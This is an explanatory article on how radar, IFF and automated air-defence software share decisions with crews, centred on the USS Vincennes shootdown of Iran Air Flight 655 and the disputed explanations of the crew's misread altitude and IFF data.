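# Software and Automation Failures in Military Accidents: USS Vincennes, the Patriot Friendly-Fire Shootdowns and USS John S. McCain

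## How crews, radars and software share decisions

Warships and air defence batteries use radar, software and people together to find, follow and attack aircraft and missiles. Several deadly accidents since the 1980s have resulted from that combination. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In 1991 a battery of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003, killing three airmen. The destroyer USS John S. McCain, where crew and software shared the task of steering, collided with a tanker in 2017 and lost ten sailors. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in 2024, and the United States lost three jets over Kuwait in 2026.

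To judge what went wrong in any of these cases, readers need some knowledge of which tasks a computer does and which a person does.

### From radar echo to firing key

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is the most detailed public record of the individual steps in such decisions, because tapes from the Vincennes recorded the button presses of most of the ship's console operators. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's combined radar, computer and missile system for air defence. In 1988, an Aegis ship handled an approaching aircraft in roughly the following stages.

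A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. A typical pulse lasts about a microsecond and is some 300 metres long, much longer than the aircraft it strikes, so the echo comes back as a blob. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (1993), a research office of the US Congress, explains that ordinary radar is therefore good at detecting aircraft but poor at showing what they look like. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

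The computer automatically combines successive radar echoes from one object into a track, a running record of the object's position, course, speed and height, and gives the track a number, all within seconds. Crews use this number to refer to the object over the ship's voice circuits and type it in to call up the data. Ships working together exchange tracks by data link, and their computers are meant to detect when two ships have given the same aircraft different numbers and keep only one.

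IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio system that helps identify whose aircraft it is by sending a query to the aircraft and reading the coded reply. In the system the Office of Technology Assessment described, the query is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them determines what information it requests. A gap of 3 microseconds is Mode 1 and a gap of 5 is Mode 2, both military; 8 microseconds is Mode 3, which civil airliners share; and 21 microseconds is Mode C, which requests altitude. A transponder on the aircraft replies with up to twelve pulses in fixed time slots. Each slot either holds a pulse or is empty, giving 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. Mode 4 is encrypted, and the transponder replies only to queries with a valid code. The Pentagon's operational testers, DOT&E, have since described equipment that carries a newer military mode, Mode 5, alongside the older modes. A later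 DOT&E assessment gave fiscal 2020 as the planned date for full capability.

A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since its transponder may be broken, jammed or switched off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had turned off their transponders when they entered enemy airspace, for fear of giving away their position. A Mode 3 reply also doesn't prove that an aircraft is civilian, because military aircraft use the mode too.

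The Office gave an example with invented numbers. If IFF correctly recognises 90 per cent of friendly aircraft, a crew that fires at everything else will endanger one friend in ten. If the crew adds a second, equally reliable test of a different kind and fires only at contacts that fail both, the share drops to 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. That holds only if the two tests fail independently, and they may not, because battle damage can disable a transponder and alter the radar signature at the same time. Even a low error rate can be too high when one side dominates the sky, because nearly all the aircraft aloft are then friendly and a few mistakes in a hundred can destroy as many of them as the enemy does.

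On the Vincennes, the computer automatically queried tracks every minute. An operator could also send queries by hand from a separate unit, and the computer did not always link the replies on that unit to a particular track.

The crew, or a rule that the crew has switched on, then gives the track an identity. One rule on the Vincennes labelled contacts flying very high at 1,150 to 2,200 knots as assumed enemies. No airliner would meet it. A person chose the label for slower contacts, starting from a standing order that every track originating in Iran was "unknown assumed enemy". An operator could also type a tag of up to 24 characters beside the symbol on the main screens. A tag naming an aircraft type was a sailor's opinion, but it might look like the computer's finding. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the investigation, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis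 as able to identify aircraft types.

Patriot automates more of this. Its software sorts tracks into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). The US Army field manual *FM 44-100-2* lists classification and identification among the radar set's functions.

A warship's commander receives this information in the combat information center, where the crew watches sensor data and controls weapons. The Vincennes had four large screens there, each 42 inches square, that showed tracks as symbols with lines for their speed and direction. The screens could not show altitude in real time. To find a contact's altitude, someone had to select its track and read the figure off a small display at a console. A captain watching the large screens learned the altitude only if someone told him.

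People decide whether the contact is a lawful target. Rules of engagement are orders stating when a unit may use force, including in self-defence. In the Gulf in 1988, they required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. They also prescribed escalating warnings, including radio calls, flares and locking on with fire-control radar. A radar lock warns a pilot only if the aircraft has equipment to detect it, which airliners do not normally carry.

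Only the captain and his tactical action officer could authorize weapons release on the Vincennes, and carrying it out took several people. One officer had to assign the target and select a missile, while another operator requested a radar to guide it. The software blocked the radar request until the officer had finished his steps. The captain also turned a key. These interlocks enforced the order of the steps but did not check whether the identification was right. The crew had little time to check it either, because a jet closing at six miles a minute covers fifty miles in just over eight minutes.

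### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

The same system can be set to leave more or fewer decisions to its crew. According to a 1987 US Army manual, Patriot's identification of targets can be automatic or manual, and its engagement of them can separately be automatic or semi-automatic. Aegis offers similar options through rules that its crews call doctrines. The table below condenses the comparison of the two systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

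| Who does the work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies | An operator weighs position, speed, IFF reply and radio emissions | Manual identification mode: the same task |
| The computer identifies | Preset rules send IFF queries, assign identities and remove false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
| A person must authorise firing | "Auto SM" doctrine: the computer flags threats and a person engages them | Semi-automatic mode |
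| The computer fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" doctrine | Automatic mode |

Identification and firing can be automated separately, so semi-automatic mode guarantees less human control than it seems to. A person must press the button to fire, but may still be relying on the machine's identification of the target.

Automatic mode is justified because a ballistic missile engagement has too many steps, happening too fast, for a person to take part in each. A crew that insisted on approving every shot against a large salvo could lose the fight. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, accepts this in *Patriot Wars* but objects that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Once it is on, the crew has few chances to influence an engagement short of halting it or aborting the missile in flight.

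### Why supervising is a different job

In semi-automatic mode the operator is "in the loop", because nothing happens until he acts. In automatic mode he is "on the loop", watching a machine that acts by itself and intervening when it errs. Engineers call this supervisory control. Hawley argues that it is a different job from semi-automatic operation, that it is harder in important respects, and that people are bad at it.

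Operators who supervise an automated system can miss its mistakes, partly because attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours. An Army general described the Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have not been handling the contacts themselves also lack a current picture of them, so they are slower to notice that something is wrong and to work out what to do. Over months, they also lose the manual skill they would need to take over. Automation can therefore increase the need for training, because supervisors must understand the machine well enough to recognise its mistakes. The rare, extreme situations in which they matter most are also the hardest to simulate.

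Hawley argued inside the Army against relying on automatic mode, so he is not a neutral witness. But his points about attention and lost familiarity draw on wider research, and he notes that airlines have seen the same loss of skill in pilots who rely on automated flight controls.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. They cite the Vincennes as an example of the opposite fault, in which a crew fails to use correct data. They also say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which overstates what the system did. It supplied accurate altitude and IFF data, from which a person could have drawn that conclusion.

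Brittleness is a system's inability to cope with situations its designers did not provide for. Software like the Patriot's applies fixed criteria, and it treats any contact that meets the criteria for a missile as a missile, however unusual the circumstances. The crew has to handle the unusual cases, "if they have the time and expertise to do so", in Hawley's words. A brittle system therefore depends on an alert crew, but supervisory control makes it hard to stay alert.

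### Two meanings of "software failure"

Developers write software to meet a specification, a written statement of what the program must do. In the narrow sense, software fails when the code doesn't meet the specification. In the broader sense, it can also fail by misleading its users, even if it meets every requirement. *Machine Failing*, an article on military software and accidents, points out that investigators who report that the software worked perfectly usually mean that it met its specification.

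Both senses appear in the Chairman's review of the Vincennes investigation. He wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" but also, without contradicting himself, recommended more human engineering of its displays to help a captain separate crucial information from the rest. The 1991 Patriot failure, a timing error in the code, comes closest to the narrow sense, while most of the other cases involve the broad one.

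The broad sense is risky because almost any operator's mistake can be described as a fault of the screen in front of him. The broad sense explains an accident only when there is evidence that the design made that particular mistake likely, for example if testers had seen it before or other crews had made it too.

Such designs often survive because of the way armed forces buy software. In waterfall development, a contractor builds software in fixed stages, from requirements through design and testing to delivery, and consults users mainly near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. *Machine Failing* quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. The article also cites an analysis of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent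 of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. The usual alternative is to build in short cycles and show each version to users. This finds more hazards, though even experienced users cannot foresee every condition of war.

### Who investigates, and what they look for

Much of the evidence on these accidents comes from official inquiries, and they answer different questions.

A military command investigation covers what the people on the scene knew, what they did and whether they acted properly. On the day of the Vincennes shootdown, the general commanding US forces in the Middle East appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty, a member of his own staff, to investigate. Fogarty concentrated on what information the captain had and whether it was accurate, and his superiors then approved or rejected his recommendations one by one. Such an investigation has access to tapes, witnesses and secret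 orders that no outsider could get, but it is less likely to examine the manufacturer. According to *Machine Failing*, Fogarty's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which built Aegis.

Armed forces convene boards of inquiry after serious losses and usually staff them with serving officers. *Machine Failing* argues that these boards avoid examining the design process so as not to implicate senior procurement officials, though this motive is hard to prove. Boards can still look beyond the individual. The Army board that examined the 2003 Patriot shootdowns recommended a reprimand for one officer, but according to Hawley it also criticised the Army's training for relying on rote drills.

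The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the McCain collision, is an independent civilian agency. Its role is to determine the probable cause of transport accidents and recommend ways to prevent more, not to assign legal blame, so it examines equipment and its makers' assumptions as readily as the crew's actions. Kahn and colleagues report, for example, that after the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, the board compared the pilots' actions with Boeing's assumptions and found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing expected.

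The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, examines whether programmes deliver what Congress paid for and seldom reconstructs accidents. Three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, it published a critical report on the testing of Aegis and five other systems. Its staff had finished their interviews that March, almost four months before the ship fired, so knowledge of the shootdown could not have influenced the witnesses' answers.

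## The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS Vincennes in 1988

Vincennes reached the Persian Gulf in late May 1988, in the last months of the Iran-Iraq War. Both countries were attacking merchant ships, and since 1987 the US Navy had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers that sailed under the American flag. In May 1987 Iraq's air force had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake. US commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. On 18 April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought in the waters where Vincennes would later shoot down the airliner. Iranian F-4 fighters joined that battle from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and the air force.

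The crew had reasons to expect an air attack in early July. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s flew a patrol from there on each of the next seven days. The task force commander had told his ships to expect Iranian retaliation around the 4 July weekend for recent Iraqi victories. According to the more fully declassified version of the investigation report, the Navy had sent Vincennes at short notice, so it missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. The ship had never been in combat, but Rear Admiral Fogarty judged its training adequate.

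### A gunfight in Iranian waters

Times are Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and miles are nautical miles. At about 03:30 on 3 July, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. The number of gunboats soon rose to 13. At 04:12 the squadron commander ordered Vincennes north to investigate, and the ship's helicopter went to watch the boats. At 06:15 the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them, and that they had seen flashes, and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away.

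Vincennes took control of Montgomery and headed for the boats at high speed. When Captain Will Rogers asked permission to open fire, Rear Admiral A. A. Less, who commanded the task force from a ship at Bahrain, first asked him to check that the boats were not leaving. The crew replied that the boats were closing in. Rogers got permission at 06:41 and opened fire two minutes later.

At 06:50, three minutes after the airliner took off, a round stuck in one of the ship's two main guns. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer put the rudder hard over at 30 knots. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the combat information center.

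The version of the report published in 1988 omitted a finding, included in the fuller text, that Vincennes "entered the territorial waters of Iran during the engagement". The rules of engagement forbade this except in certain cases, such as pursuing an attacker who still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. The finding does not give the time of entry, but two of the crew's radio warnings to the airliner described the ship as operating in international waters.

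### A late departure

Flight 655 was an Airbus A300 on a regular service to Dubai. It was scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas at 9:50 local time but took off at 10:17 (06:47 Greenwich time). The control tower cleared the pilot to climb to 14,000 feet along an airway 20 miles wide and gave him a Mode 3 transponder code, 6760. The tower had previously warned airlines of fighting in the strait, but it did not warn this flight.

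The 27-minute delay mattered because the crew of the Vincennes had a list of scheduled airline flights, which the task force had sent to its ships for the first time on 28 June. When the new track appeared, the sailor who supervised identification checked the list, but no flight on it matched. The next scheduled departure from Bandar Abbas was at 12:40 local time.

### How information reached the captain

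Rogers sat in front of the large screens in the combat information center, with his chief adviser on air warfare at the console to his left. The Navy blacked out the adviser's name, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* identified him as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. The tactical action officer directed the fight against the boats.

Under the ship's ordinary battle plan, the anti-air warfare coordinator assessed air contacts for the captain. Rogers changed this for the Gulf. He moved Lustig, his best officer in that field, out of the coordinator's seat, seated him at his own side and made him responsible for the air defence of the whole force. A much less experienced officer became coordinator and, in Fogarty's view, worked largely as a console operator. Lustig also had to speak by radio to Less's headquarters about both the boats and the aircraft, which left him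 less able to check things himself.

The coordinator and the enlisted specialists who handled air tracks worked in a part of the room known as "Air Alley". Two of these specialists were central to the shootdown. The identification supervisor operated the IFF equipment, and the tactical information coordinator kept the air picture up to date and reported it. They spoke over an internal voice circuit meant only for the officers and sailors coordinating the battle. So many others had joined the circuit that it became badly degraded, and the crew had to keep switching to a second one.

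Rogers learned about the aircraft almost entirely by listening to this circuit and to Lustig. He kept his large screen showing the boats, and he did not normally read the small display at his console because he thought his operators were better trained to do so.

### Seven minutes

The table compares the ship's tapes with the crew's reports. The tapes did not capture what Rogers, Lustig and the tactical action officer did at their consoles, so those actions are known only from testimony. The Aegis computer recorded the same IFF reply, Mode 3 code 6760, from takeoff until the missiles struck.

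| Time | What the Aegis recordings show | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | First detection at 47 miles and 900 feet, climbing; code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy". Several men later recall hearing of an F-14 from the ship's signals intelligence room, whose operator denies having said it |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots, climbing. The track number changes from 4474 to 4131, the number used by USS Sides | No report to the captain appears in the timeline |
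| 06:49 | About 40 miles, climbing | The ship's first radio warning gives 4,000 feet and 303 knots |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, climbing; still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor announces a military reply, Mode 2 code 1100, and a "possible F-14". Lustig reports an inbound F-14 to Less's headquarters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots, climbing | Lustig says the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. One officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
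| 06:52 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles and about 10,000 feet at 20 miles; 360 knots | One operator later recalls saying on another circuit that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles and 12,000 feet at 14 miles; 371, then 382 knots | Heights passed to the captain are correct until about 06:53:45. He then hears that the aircraft is descending and gaining speed |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots, climbing | More reports of falling height |
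| 06:54:05 | | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots; the first missile leaves, the second a second later | Operators later recall about 7,800 feet and 445 knots, descending |
| 06:54:43 | First missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | |

The officer who suggested that the track was a commercial aircraft had watched it climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up to tell Rogers and Lustig, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The timeline records no further discussion of the idea.

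Rogers did not fire at 20 miles, although Lustig asked him to. His equipment had picked up no F-14 radar emissions, and he waited, though he knew an F-14 could fly with its radar off. By about ten miles he thought he could wait no longer, because the ship's missiles became less likely to hit at shorter range and Iran had air-launched Maverick missiles that could reach 13 miles. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

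It is unclear how long Rogers had been hearing that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put it at 20 to 30 seconds. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, placed the false reports within the last minute and 40 seconds. The tactical information coordinator testified that he noticed no change in height until the aircraft was 11 miles away. The tapes show it 12 miles away at 06:54:00 and 10 miles away at 06:54:19, so by his account he made his first false report at about the moment Rogers turned the key, or just after. But Lustig remembered hearing continuous reports of falling height before then.

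The tapes also show confusion over the firing procedure. A missile operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times, but it had no effect because the new anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed his own steps. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

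The wreckage fell about six and a half miles east of Hengam Island, and all 290 people aboard died. At 07:19 Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14. Its written report that evening still described a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet that had sent a military code. By then the task force knew that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

### The radio warnings

The timeline lists nine warnings. Vincennes sent five on the military distress frequency and three on the civil one, and USS Sides sent the last civil warning. The Los Angeles Times reported 12 at the time. The military calls had little chance of working, because the task force had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency. Vincennes addressed some of these calls to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14".

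The civil calls gave the aircraft's course and speed, and either its position or its distance from the ship. None of the calls from Vincennes mentioned code 6760, which would have told the pilot that the ship meant him. Fogarty found such warnings ambiguous for this reason. He also thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because the pilot was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. Crowe was harsher, calling the pilot's failure to monitor the frequency and answer "significantly negligent".

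Responding to a challenge could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June, a British Airways crew near Dubai obeyed a US warship's order to turn and almost hit another civil aircraft. Of the 150 challenges that US ships issued in the Gulf in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so the crew of the Vincennes had little experience of challenging an airliner.

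### What USS Sides concluded

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. One of its operators remembered reading an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode 3 code close to the aircraft's actual one. He identified the contact as a "HAJ" flight, the crews' name for this regular Iran Air service. He and a shipmate recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man aboard described growing excitement and shouting in the combat information center about a commercial aircraft.

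The captain of Sides, however, concluded that the contact was no threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. His reasoning did not depend on the aircraft being an airliner. He noted a height of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west.

This is good evidence that a crew could read the aircraft's height and code correctly that morning, but weaker evidence that Rogers should have reached the same judgment. His situation was different because the aircraft was flying straight towards Vincennes but crossing in front of Sides, and Sides was not fighting gunboats. Fogarty had no data tapes from Sides, so the account relies on statements given after everyone knew what the aircraft was. Sides had come under Rogers's tactical control at 06:51, but the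 timeline contains no message telling Rogers what the crew or captain of Sides thought.

The other ships could provide little additional information. Montgomery never detected the aircraft on radar, though its captain saw the missiles hit. Rear Admiral Less had no working data link and could not check Vincennes's reports. He agreed to the engagement but told the crew to warn the aircraft first.

### The official findings

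Fogarty submitted his report on 28 July. He found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were valid. The airliner had climbed steadily inside its airway and had never sent a Mode 2 reply. At least two of the reports given to Rogers, that the aircraft was sending a military code and that it was descending, were therefore false. The aircraft was about three and a half miles from the middle of the airway, which the crew had thought unusual for an airliner.

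Because the tapes differed so much from the witnesses' memories, Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. How each misreading arose is more disputed.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. The fuller text bases the judgment of prudence on information "available to and used by" Rogers, while the text that the US Department of Defense released in 1988 refers only to information he used. This difference matters because the correct height was available on the consoles around him. Fogarty also wrote that a captain relying on Aegis alone "might not have engaged".

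Crist endorsed the report on 5 August and agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the information he had. But he faulted Lustig for passing on unchecked reports that the aircraft was descending, when Lustig could have seen on the display in front of him that it was climbing. Crist thought Lustig's last report "may have been pivotal". He rejected Fogarty's recommendation that nobody be disciplined and issued Lustig a non-punitive letter of censure.

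Crowe disagreed on both points. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that he listed three mistakes at the press conference on 19 August: the supposed descent, the supposed military signal and a report that the aircraft was outside the airway. He held that even together they did not change the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the track would have remained an assumed enemy. An attacker could send a civil code, or none, and could attack from 13,000 feet as well as from a dive. Rogers still faced an aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was flying towards him during a gunfight and was not answering.

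Crowe's argument shows that no single error was enough to cause the shootdown, but it is less convincing about the errors' combined effect. Under the rules of engagement, hostile intent could justify firing without positive identification, and a fighter diving at the ship is much stronger evidence of hostile intent than a climbing aircraft of unknown type. Fogarty said Rogers based his decision mainly on 16 considerations, which included both the Mode 2 code and the descent.

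Fogarty wrote that Iran shared responsibility for the disaster because it let an airliner fly low near a battle. Crowe went further, arguing that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the fight. The long dispute over Captain Rogers's conduct came to include whether Iran had started the fight and whether Rogers should have been there at all.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the report on 19 August and withdrew the censure, as Crowe had recommended. A non-punitive letter is supposed to be a private lesson that does not affect an officer's career, and Carlucci told reporters that the publicity had made that impossible. The endorsements show that Crist proposed the censure, although the Los Angeles Times attributed it to Fogarty's panel. President Reagan accepted the findings, and nobody aboard the ship was disciplined.

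### Changes to displays and training

Fogarty recommended that the Navy redesign the large screens to show altitude. Crowe added that they should indicate whether a contact was ascending or descending, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. The fuller text also contains a proposal to make the area that the IFF unit queried follow the track an operator had selected. On the Vincennes, an operator had to move that area by hand.

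Fogarty also wanted a stronger anti-air warfare coordinator on the Vincennes and the captain's air adviser relieved of radio-talking duties. Crowe wanted the adviser or the coordinator to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the tactical picture just before firing. Fogarty asked for warnings to quote an aircraft's transponder code, but Crist considered the task force's own revised wording adequate.

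The rules of engagement stayed the same, but Crist ordered a correction to the task force's instruction to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy. The correction is relevant to Crowe's claim that the F-14 label made no difference, because he based that claim on the assumed-enemy label the airliner had received under this instruction.

Fogarty proposed fleet-wide training in telling airliners from attackers in crowded skies. In live missile exercises, some target drones would fly like airliners, transmitting civil codes, close to simulated enemies. He also called for research into combat stress, and Crist suggested overloading crews in simulated battles to measure the effect. Carlucci cautioned that a simulator could not reproduce everything the crew had faced, including the number of voices in their earphones.

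## Why the Vincennes crew misread its own radar data

The consoles on the Vincennes showed a climbing aircraft sending a civil code, but the crew reported a descending F-14 sending a military one. Tapes preserved the data second by second, but nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits, so what the men said to one another is known only from their memories. Investigators began collecting their accounts three days after the ship reported shooting down a fighter.

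Some of the people who offered explanations had something to protect. When news leaked in August 1988 that the inquiry blamed the crew, Time magazine reported suspicions in Washington that the leak was meant to shield Aegis from criticism. Captain Rogers defended his crew in a memoir, *Storm Center*, and supplied much of the material for the theory that the computer was at fault.

### The military code

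The false IFF code has the best-supported explanation. The unit that displayed Mode 2 code 1100 queried a small area, called a range gate, which the operator had to move by hand. According to the US Department of Defense investigation, the identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. If a military aircraft parked there answered the query, its reply would have appeared on his unit as though it came from the airliner.

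A parked aircraft nearly 50 miles away would normally be below the horizon. But that morning the air over the Gulf formed a duct up to about 485 feet high, a layer that bends radio waves back towards the surface and carries them much farther than usual. Pilots at Bandar Abbas also switched on their transponders before takeoff, as the airliner's pilot had done.

Investigators never established which aircraft replied. Time's sources named a C-130 transport at the airfield, though the magazine noted that a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's. Fogarty pointed to an aircraft that took off about when Vincennes fired and was sending Mode 1 code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode 2 code 1100. But the identification supervisor had announced the code he read about four minutes earlier, so that aircraft would have had to be transmitting before takeoff.

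One air controller said he also saw code 1100 and wrote it on his console shortly before the missiles hit. The Aegis computer held no such code for the track. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a civil reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14.

### The F-14 label

The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100, so the crew took the code to mean that the aircraft was an F-14. A console operator then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen, where the senior officers could see it.

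Some of the crew may have suspected a fighter before the code appeared. Three men remembered hearing of a fighter at takeoff, about three minutes before the supervisor's announcement, though one of them remembered an F-4. Lustig, the captain's air adviser, admitted that he had been influenced by the warning about the holiday weekend, the arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an earlier F-14 that had sent code 1100, the Iranian patrol plane to the west and the gunfight. Most of these gave him reason to expect an attack that day but no information about this particular aircraft.

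The other data did little to correct the label. US forces had seen Iranian F-14s patrol at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370, so the contact's speed fitted both. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes and followed civil airways. The airliner carried a weather radar that the ship's receivers could have recognised, but none of the three American ships detected it. The remaining evidence was altitude, which Fogarty called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft did not intend to attack.

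### The reported descent and "scenario fulfillment"

The official explanation of the false descent is "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously misperceives data that do not fit as data that do. The tactical information coordinator believed that an F-14 was ignoring warnings and heading for his ship. On this account, he perceived the falling altitude and rising speed that an attack would involve.

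Fogarty also thought relations within the team had contributed to the misreading. The coordinator considered the new anti-air warfare coordinator weak and inexperienced, and informally took the lead himself. He testified that he used "every open shot" on the voice circuit to keep his superiors from forgetting the aircraft. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Lustig said he passed on the coordinator's reports because "I had no reason to doubt them."

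General Crist accepted the diagnosis largely because he could find no logical explanation for what the coordinator reported. The coordinator's display would have shown a steady climb.

The main critics of this account were Nancy Roberts, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain whose thesis Roberts supervised there. In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, Roberts (1992) quotes a draft report by the Navy's medical team, which Rogers had printed in his memoir. In the draft, the team called it "highly implausible" that five or more people looking at separate displays would share one misperception. The team also found the crew psychologically fit and recommended no changes. Roberts dates the team's departure to 7 August, ten days after Fogarty had signed his report, so the draft may have been written after the medical advice he relied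 on. She adds that the five psychologists were working from the official papers when they later told Congress that stress and complex technology had produced predictable errors.

The draft's argument requires five independent observers, and it is doubtful that there were five. Admiral Crowe noted that three other men supported the coordinator but might not have reached their view separately. They were listening to the same circuits. Their memories may also have shifted. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles, but the tapes show that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreck was falling. Several others remembered a similar height at the time of firing. That later reading could explain these memories, but not the reports Rogers heard before he turned the key.

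Fogarty offered a simpler explanation: the coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for height, or he might have confused the two figures on his display. This fits rather well with Crist's summary of the reports as a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. Listeners who expected thousands of feet would have heard exactly that rate if the coordinator called out "eleven, ten, nine" miles, and he testified to making reports at about those ranges. But he remembered the height falling, so he would have had to misread the display as well as be misheard. A mix-up at 11 miles also can't explain why two other men remembered a descent beginning at 20 miles or more.

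### The track-number hypothesis

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, argued that the men had read accurate data about the wrong aircraft. She took the sequence of events from Rogers, whom she interviewed. Each ship on the data link was supposed to number its tracks from its own block, which was 4400 to 4576 for Vincennes and 3400 to 3576 for Sides. Rogers's account runs as follows:

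1. Both ships detected the airliner at about 06:47. Vincennes numbered it 4474. Sides called it 4130, a number outside its block, then briefly dropped off the link and entered the aircraft again as 4131.
2. The Aegis computer on Vincennes worked out that the two tracks were one aircraft. It kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.
3. In the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer USS Spruance gave number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft, which was descending and accelerating. The British warship HMS Manchester then joined the link and passed the A-6's track to Vincennes.
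4. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the old number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and the computer returned the A-6's data.
5. The operator reported a contact descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, and further reports of a descent followed from other consoles.

The investigation's record confirms that the airliner's track number changed and that 4474 came back into use. In the minute after 06:52, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although its highest speed on the tapes before the missiles hit was 385. The match between the remembered speeds and the other aircraft's speed is the best evidence that somebody passed on that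 aircraft's data.

Only inference or Rogers's word supports the claims that the distant aircraft was an A-6, that he asked about it by its old number, and that someone announced the answer. The published report contains no testimony from the operator who made the five-second query.

Several details count against the hypothesis. The operator's display would also have shown a range of 110 miles, while everyone was watching a contact about 20 miles away. The number 4474 was in Vincennes's block, so Spruance should not have issued it. The tactical information coordinator, the main source of the false reports, remembered noticing the number change while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away.

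The timing is a bigger problem. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the query, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. Fogarty found that the altitudes reported to the captain were correct until about then. The other aircraft's data was therefore probably gone from the system before the false reports began, unless Lustig correctly remembered earlier ones.

Dotterway also compared 18 remembered altitudes with the tapes. They mostly agreed until about 06:52, then diverged. She removed the memories that matched the real climb, along with two that fit neither the climb nor a descent, and found that the rest formed a consistent descent. But she had chosen those points because they disagreed with the climb, so they would probably have looked like a descent whatever caused the mistakes.

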